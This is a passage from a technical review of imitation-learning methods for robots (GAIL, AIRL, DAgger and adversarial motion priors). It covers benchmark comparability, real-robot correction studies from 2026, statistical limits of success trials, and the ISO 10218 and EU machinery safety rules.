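| Method | Needs, besides recordings | Improves | Own errors | New starts and pushes | Changed dynamics | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Long practice | Match with the states the expert visits | Beats cloning when demonstrations are scarce | Often fails from distant starts; adapts to noise if it keeps training | Old policy fails in an altered maze and on a disabled ant | Bound on average reward under training conditions |
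| AIRL | Practice, then retraining after a change | Reusable reward | About as good as GAIL | Did not learn the task in the one test | Reward transfers, policy does not | Recovery of a state-only reward, under strict conditions |
| VAIL | Practice | Training stability | Beats GAIL on motion capture | Untested | Tested only as an addition to AIRL, in a mirrored maze | Useful gradients in a simplified setting |
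| DART | An expert who can work despite noise | Data on recoveries | Often matches DAgger | A variant copes with wider starts on a real arm | Untested | Error bound for a simpler relative |
| DAgger | An expert on call, and a robot that can fail safely | Data on the learner's mistakes | Strong, unless early rollouts are poor | A variant withstands disturbed actions | 4% success in new mazes | Bound on expected cost over the learner's own states |

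DAgger's bound depends on the strongly convex loss discussed earlier. Pfrommer and colleagues note that the data DAgger needs grow about linearly with the horizon under such a loss, but quadratically if the loss is merely convex.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Comparing scores across papers is an unreliable way to fill the gaps in the table, because the same method can score very differently on what is nominally the same robot. On HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 4,516 in Ho and Ermon's experiments, 1,643 in Fu and colleagues' and −863 in Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's. The experts, the amounts of data and the implementations all differed. The differences between these scores are larger than most of the gaps between methods within a single paper.

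The experts in the walking-robot comparisons were also programs, so a ranking based on them may not hold for human experts, who find DAgger, DART and TaSIL harder to work with.

Budgets also measure different things. If we count demonstrations, GAIL appears to need little data, because the count leaves out millions of practice steps. If we measure expert runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, DAgger's labels count for no more than an ordinary demonstration. For the butterfly drone, the sensible unit would be minutes of computing. Each unit favours a different method, and a single score doesn't show which unit was used.

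Test length also matters. Zhang and colleagues and Pfrommer and colleagues both used runs of 300 steps, while many tests of the same robots last 1,000. A deviation that grows by 1% per step becomes about 20 times larger after 300 steps and about 21,000 times larger after 1,000, so a policy could pass the shorter test comfortably and fail the longer one.

Average rewards also hide rare failures, as GAIL's worst runs showed earlier. Medians, which Zhang and colleagues plotted, hide them even more, because a policy can fall over in a tenth of its runs with little effect on the median.

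Finally, many standard benchmarks barely test new starting states. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful run of MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and replayed the same actions from 100 other starting states. A replay ignores the state, so it cannot correct any deviation, yet it scored −104.9 on average, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task.

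On Hopper, a method that looked up the most similar recorded state at each step and copied the expert's action scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert. Cloning failed on Hopper in Ho and Ermon's tests with four demonstrations, so the task is not easy for every learner. But with plenty of data, a high score on Hopper shows little more than that the test resembles the recordings. The 40-metre square used by Han and colleagues is more informative, because the experimenter controls how far each starting point lies from the demonstrations and can see at what distance a policy begins to fail.

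## Use on real robots without a guarantee

Most of the comparisons so far ran in simulation, where a fall does no damage. In 2026, real robots folded laundry, handled small objects and climbed stairs under policies trained with DAgger or with descendants of GAIL. None of these policies had a stability guarantee, so they test Abyaneh and colleagues' claim that the lack of one limits such methods on real robots.

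### Learning from corrections on real arms and hands

XR-2 is a vision-language-action model that controls a wheeled, two-armed robot. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how operators correct several robots running the same policy, taking over and handing back control as in HG-DAgger. Three rounds of retraining on these corrections raised the success rate at folding clothes from 58% to 74%, then 82%, and finally 93%.

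In a separate experiment, ordinary demonstrations stopped helping before the task was solved. Success at folding rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to states that the policy reaches but the demonstrators do not, which is covariate shift again. The two experiments started from different policies, so we cannot use them to calculate how many hours of demonstrations would help as much as one hour of corrections.

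The corrections went mainly to the weaker skills. Half were split evenly among the ten sub-tasks, so each received at least 5%, which helps the policy retain what it already does well. A formula divided the other half according to how often the policy failed at each sub-task. If folding succeeds 58% of the time and the other nine sub-tasks 90%, folding gets about 18% of the corrections.

In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected their first demonstrations without a robot. People wore a headset and robot-like grippers while they folded boxes and hung up jackets, and software converted their movements into robot commands. The first policies got 6.8% of the way through these two tasks on average. One round of 60 corrected robot runs per task raised this to 50.7%, and a second round raised it to 79.8%. These figures measure progress through the stages of a task, not the share of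 runs that succeeded.

Some of that gain probably has little to do with recovery. The headset and grippers record positions but no forces, so a policy cannot learn from the human demonstrations how hard to press a cardboard tab. The corrected runs contain real robot commands, and a policy trained on those runs alone reached 73.4%.

Taking over from the policy is harder when the robot has fingers. The operator may notice a mistake seconds after it happens, and the operator's hand is usually in a different pose from the robot's. A sudden switch would jerk the fingers, and the jerk would be recorded as part of the correction. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, therefore store the last five seconds of the robot's motion. The operator picks a moment before the mistake, the robot returns to its pose at that moment, and the operator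 matches that pose before taking over. The hand commands then change gradually from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds.

Rewinding restores the robot's joints, but not necessarily the objects it was handling. The robot could not put a marker pen back where it had been while rotating it within one hand, so Zhu, Yao and colleagues did not use DAgger for that task. Corrections were possible when the robot passed the pen from one hand to the other, and success on that task rose from 10% to 65% after 50 corrections, but only to 70% after 50 more. Both tasks reached 20 successes in 20 runs only after reinforcement learning on the real robot added small adjustments to the existing policy.

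DAgger did better than additional demonstrations when both used the same number of episodes. This comparison gives DAgger an advantage, because 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of human work, while 100 demonstrations took 2.0 hours. 100 reinforcement-learning runs took 1.2 hours of human work, because a person only had to watch, reset the scene and label the result.

### Adversarial imitation on legged robots

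Plain GAIL needs too much practice for most hardware, so engineers train its descendants in simulation and transfer the finished policy. One such descendant, *adversarial motion priors*, comes from computer animation. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) brought it to a four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. Their reward combines a task with a style:

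$$r=0.35\,r_{\text{task}}+0.65\,\max\!\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big].$$

The robot's task is to move at a commanded speed. The discriminator $D$ learns to output 1 for pairs of successive states from 4.5 seconds of German Shepherd motion capture and −1 for pairs from the robot. Its input excludes actions because the motion capture contains no motor commands. The style reward stays between 0 and 1, which prevents the reward spikes that can disrupt GAIL training.

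Training took 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of robot time, which the simulator completed in 16 hours. The simulator varied the friction, the robot's mass and the strength of its motor response, and changed the robot's velocity at random moments. The policy was therefore trained with pushes and altered dynamics, which GAIL's objective does not require. Policies trained without any style reward made the robot's legs vibrate so violently that Escontrela and colleagues did not try them on the real robot. Here imitation made the motion gentle enough for hardware, and the varied simulation probably prepared the policy for disturbances.

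Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, used the same approach on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with a depth camera. It walked over stairs and flat ground for four minutes without falling. They also tested a penalty that discourages the robot from stepping on edges, with these success rates:

| Terrain | Simulation, no penalty | Robot, no penalty | Simulation, penalty | Robot, penalty |
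|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 8 of 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.8% | 6 of 10 | 99.95% | 10 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 99.9% | 3 of 10 | 100% | 8 of 10 |

The problem was barely visible in simulation. On the real robot, a foot placed on an edge sometimes slipped, which put the robot in a state unlike its training data, and it fell immediately. Across the three terrains, the penalty raised the number of successes from 17 to 28 out of 30, which is unlikely to be chance. The penalty worked by keeping the robot away from dangerous states. The experiment does not show that the robot got better at recovering from a slip.

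Other work trains recovery directly. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, use one discriminator for walking and running and another for getting up. The second takes over when the body tilts past a threshold, which they put at about 37 degrees, although their formula gives 66. A real G1 stood up from lying on its front and on its back, then walked and ran under the same policy. Lu and colleagues report no success rates, so the test shows that the robot can recover from a fall but not how reliably.

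The best measurements of recovery from pushes come from simulation. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the discriminator compare the robot's momentum and the forces under its feet instead of its poses. The push from which the robot recovered in 80% of trials was 16.7% stronger than with ordinary motion priors, and recovery took about half as long. Training included pushes for all the policies. In the tests on the real robot, people pushed it by hand, and the researchers compared the behaviour only by eye.

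### What engineers use instead of a proof

In the 2026 work on arms and hands, the main safeguard during data collection was a person who watched the robot and took over when needed. A person can recognise a crumpled sleeve or a slipping pen without a formal definition of failure. As with HG-DAgger, this safeguard works only if failures develop slowly enough for the person to react.

A low-level controller handles the fast part of the motion. XR-2 plans ten times a second, while a motion controller under it runs at 1,000 times a second. On the hiking humanoid, the policy outputs target joint positions $a$, and the controller turns them into torques:

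$$\tau=k_p(a-q)-k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the measured joint position and $\dot q$ its velocity. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. With suitable gains, the joint settles at its target even if the policy is poor. But if the target is wrong, the joint settles in the wrong place. On a legged robot these loops also leave balance to the policy, since every joint can be exactly where it should be while the whole body tips over.

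The type of command a policy outputs can also help. In tests by Liu and colleagues, policies that gave each joint an absolute target averaged a 77.7% completion rate across three tasks. Policies that gave relative movements averaged 27.5%, because their errors added up until the robot drifted into unfamiliar states. Using absolute targets removed much of this compounding error without any proof of stability.

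Zhu, Yao and colleagues prevent sudden jumps by allowing each joint command to change by at most 10 degrees per step, at 30 steps per second. This still permits 300 degrees per second. If a shoulder turned that fast with the hand half a metre from its axis, the hand would move at about 2.6 metres per second. The limit protects the mechanism, but protecting a person nearby would require a much lower one.

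Runtime monitors can stop the robot or call for help automatically, as some of the DAgger gates do. The European Commission's examples of AI safety functions include a system that prevents a machine from starting when it detects abnormal behaviour. But a learned monitor, like the gates, can misjudge unfamiliar states.

### How much a series of successes proves

Repeated trials are the most direct substitute for a proof. The earlier figure for 300 successful runs comes from a short calculation that works for any number of runs. If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the others, it succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

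$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The humanoid's ten successes on the stairs are therefore compatible with a fall in one of every four attempts, and the 20 successes on each marker task with a failure rate of 14%. MoE-DAgger's 50 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 6%, or about six collisions a day for a robot that does the job 100 times daily. With one failure in 50 runs, the upper limit rises to about 9%.

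These figures also apply only if the test resembles the job. Liu and colleagues spread their 20 runs over only four starting arrangements, which tells us less than 20 different ones would. Zhu, Yao and colleagues kept the lighting roughly constant and varied the pen's starting pose only within the range of the training data. Small changes in conditions can cause many more failures. Xu and colleagues found that a policy with 85% success on slightly varied clothes and starting positions could exceed 95% under the exact training conditions, so the variation at least tripled the failure rate.

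Each round of DAgger produces a new policy, so engineers cannot simply count earlier policies' successes as its own. To have evidence for a failure rate of 0.1%, they need about 3,000 successful runs of the final version.

### What the safety rules ask for

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, relies on separate protective functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the mandatory ones include an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to at most 250 millimetres per second. Where people and robots work without a fence between them, the standard can also limit the force and pressure of contact. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition.

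Each protective function has a performance level, which sets how reliably it must work. By default, the protective stop and reduced speed need level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Testing alone could not establish this for a learned policy, because it would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years on one robot. For a stop circuit, engineers can calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. This is a good reason to keep the protective functions separate from the policy. With a reliable speed limit and stop, an unstable arm can still ruin the workpiece, but it is much less likely to injure someone.

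According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It would therefore not cover some of the robots described here, such as a laundry robot in a private home or a humanoid on a public path, although ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard's safety principles can be used for other robots.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires manufacturers to assess risks over the product's life, including risks from intended changes in its behaviour. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure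 a safety function, as well as machinery with such systems built in.

This duty depends on whether the learned system ensures safety. A policy that folds shirts behind a conventional protective stop would not normally trigger it. A vision system that learns to detect people and stops the arm could trigger it if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. It is less clear how that term applies to a network whose parameters stay fixed after training.

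The rules for AI in machinery are still incomplete. A July 2026 EU amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's full regime for high-risk systems. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards for AI exist yet under that regulation. Future standards might accept a stability certificate as evidence of robustness, but neither IBF Solutions nor EUROGIP describes a requirement to provide one. As far as these accounts go, the lack of a stability proof does not by itself keep a learned controller off the market.

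### Where the substitutes run out

Stopping is a safe response for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid that loses motor power halfway up the stairs falls, possibly onto someone. Slowing down is also limiting, since the hiking robot reached 2.5 metres per second, ten times the reduced speed for industrial robots. When a machine has to keep moving to stay upright, safety depends partly on the policy's ability to recover.

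Unattended work is difficult even when no one can get hurt. A robot that successfully folds 93% of garments has only a 48% chance of folding ten in a row, if the failures are independent, so someone must stay available to help. One person may be able to look after several robots, but the number depends on how often they fail and how long each failure takes to fix.

Trials also tend to miss rare states. If a particular tangle of cloth occurs once in 1,000 runs, a test of 50 runs has about a 5% chance of including it. Operators' corrections tend to miss these states too, because operators can only correct what happens while they are watching. A valid certificate would cover every start within its stated region, including those that no test sampled.

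Collecting more experience can damage the robot. During reinforcement learning on the real hands, Zhu, Yao and colleagues limited the size of the corrections, the range of hand motions and the speed of joint commands. Legged robots can instead be trained in simulation, where falls do no damage, but the policy then depends on how accurately the simulator models contact. The edge experiment shows what can happen when the simulator is wrong.

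### Is the missing guarantee the main obstacle?

Legged robots provide the strongest support for Abyaneh and colleagues' view. The humanoid entered a state it had not practised and fell before anyone could intervene, despite near-perfect scores in simulation. Every method in this section still needed supervision or many tests, both of which cost money. A guarantee that the robot would recover could replace some of that work.

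For arms and hands, other problems were more pressing. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to lift a canister out of a deep box. Its elbow hit the rim on every run until the software accounted for the surroundings when converting human movements into robot motion. Across three tasks, that change raised average progress by 64 percentage points. Training the policy to rely less on camera views that the robot could not reproduce added another 14 points. A proof that the arm converges to its planned path would have fixed neither problem, because the path went through the rim of the box and the policy was receiving unfamiliar camera images.

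XR-2 was also limited mostly by data. It needed many hours of demonstrations and three rounds of human corrections to reach 93%, and a certificate for the arm's motion would not have helped the policy work out how to grasp a crumpled shirt. Developers who avoid adversarial training also give practical reasons. *HuMBLE* (2026), which presents a walking controller for the Atlas humanoid, mentions that adversarial training is sensitive to reward scaling and discriminator design, and that it gives users only indirect control over the robot's behaviour.

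The missing guarantee matters less when someone can catch a failure and undo it. An operator can fix a badly folded shirt in a few seconds, so reliability and labour decide whether the robot is worth using. When a humanoid walks among people, an operator may have no time to intervene and the robot has no safe way to stop, so a guarantee would be far more valuable. It would also be much harder to obtain, because the proof would have to cover the contact at every footstep, including slips.
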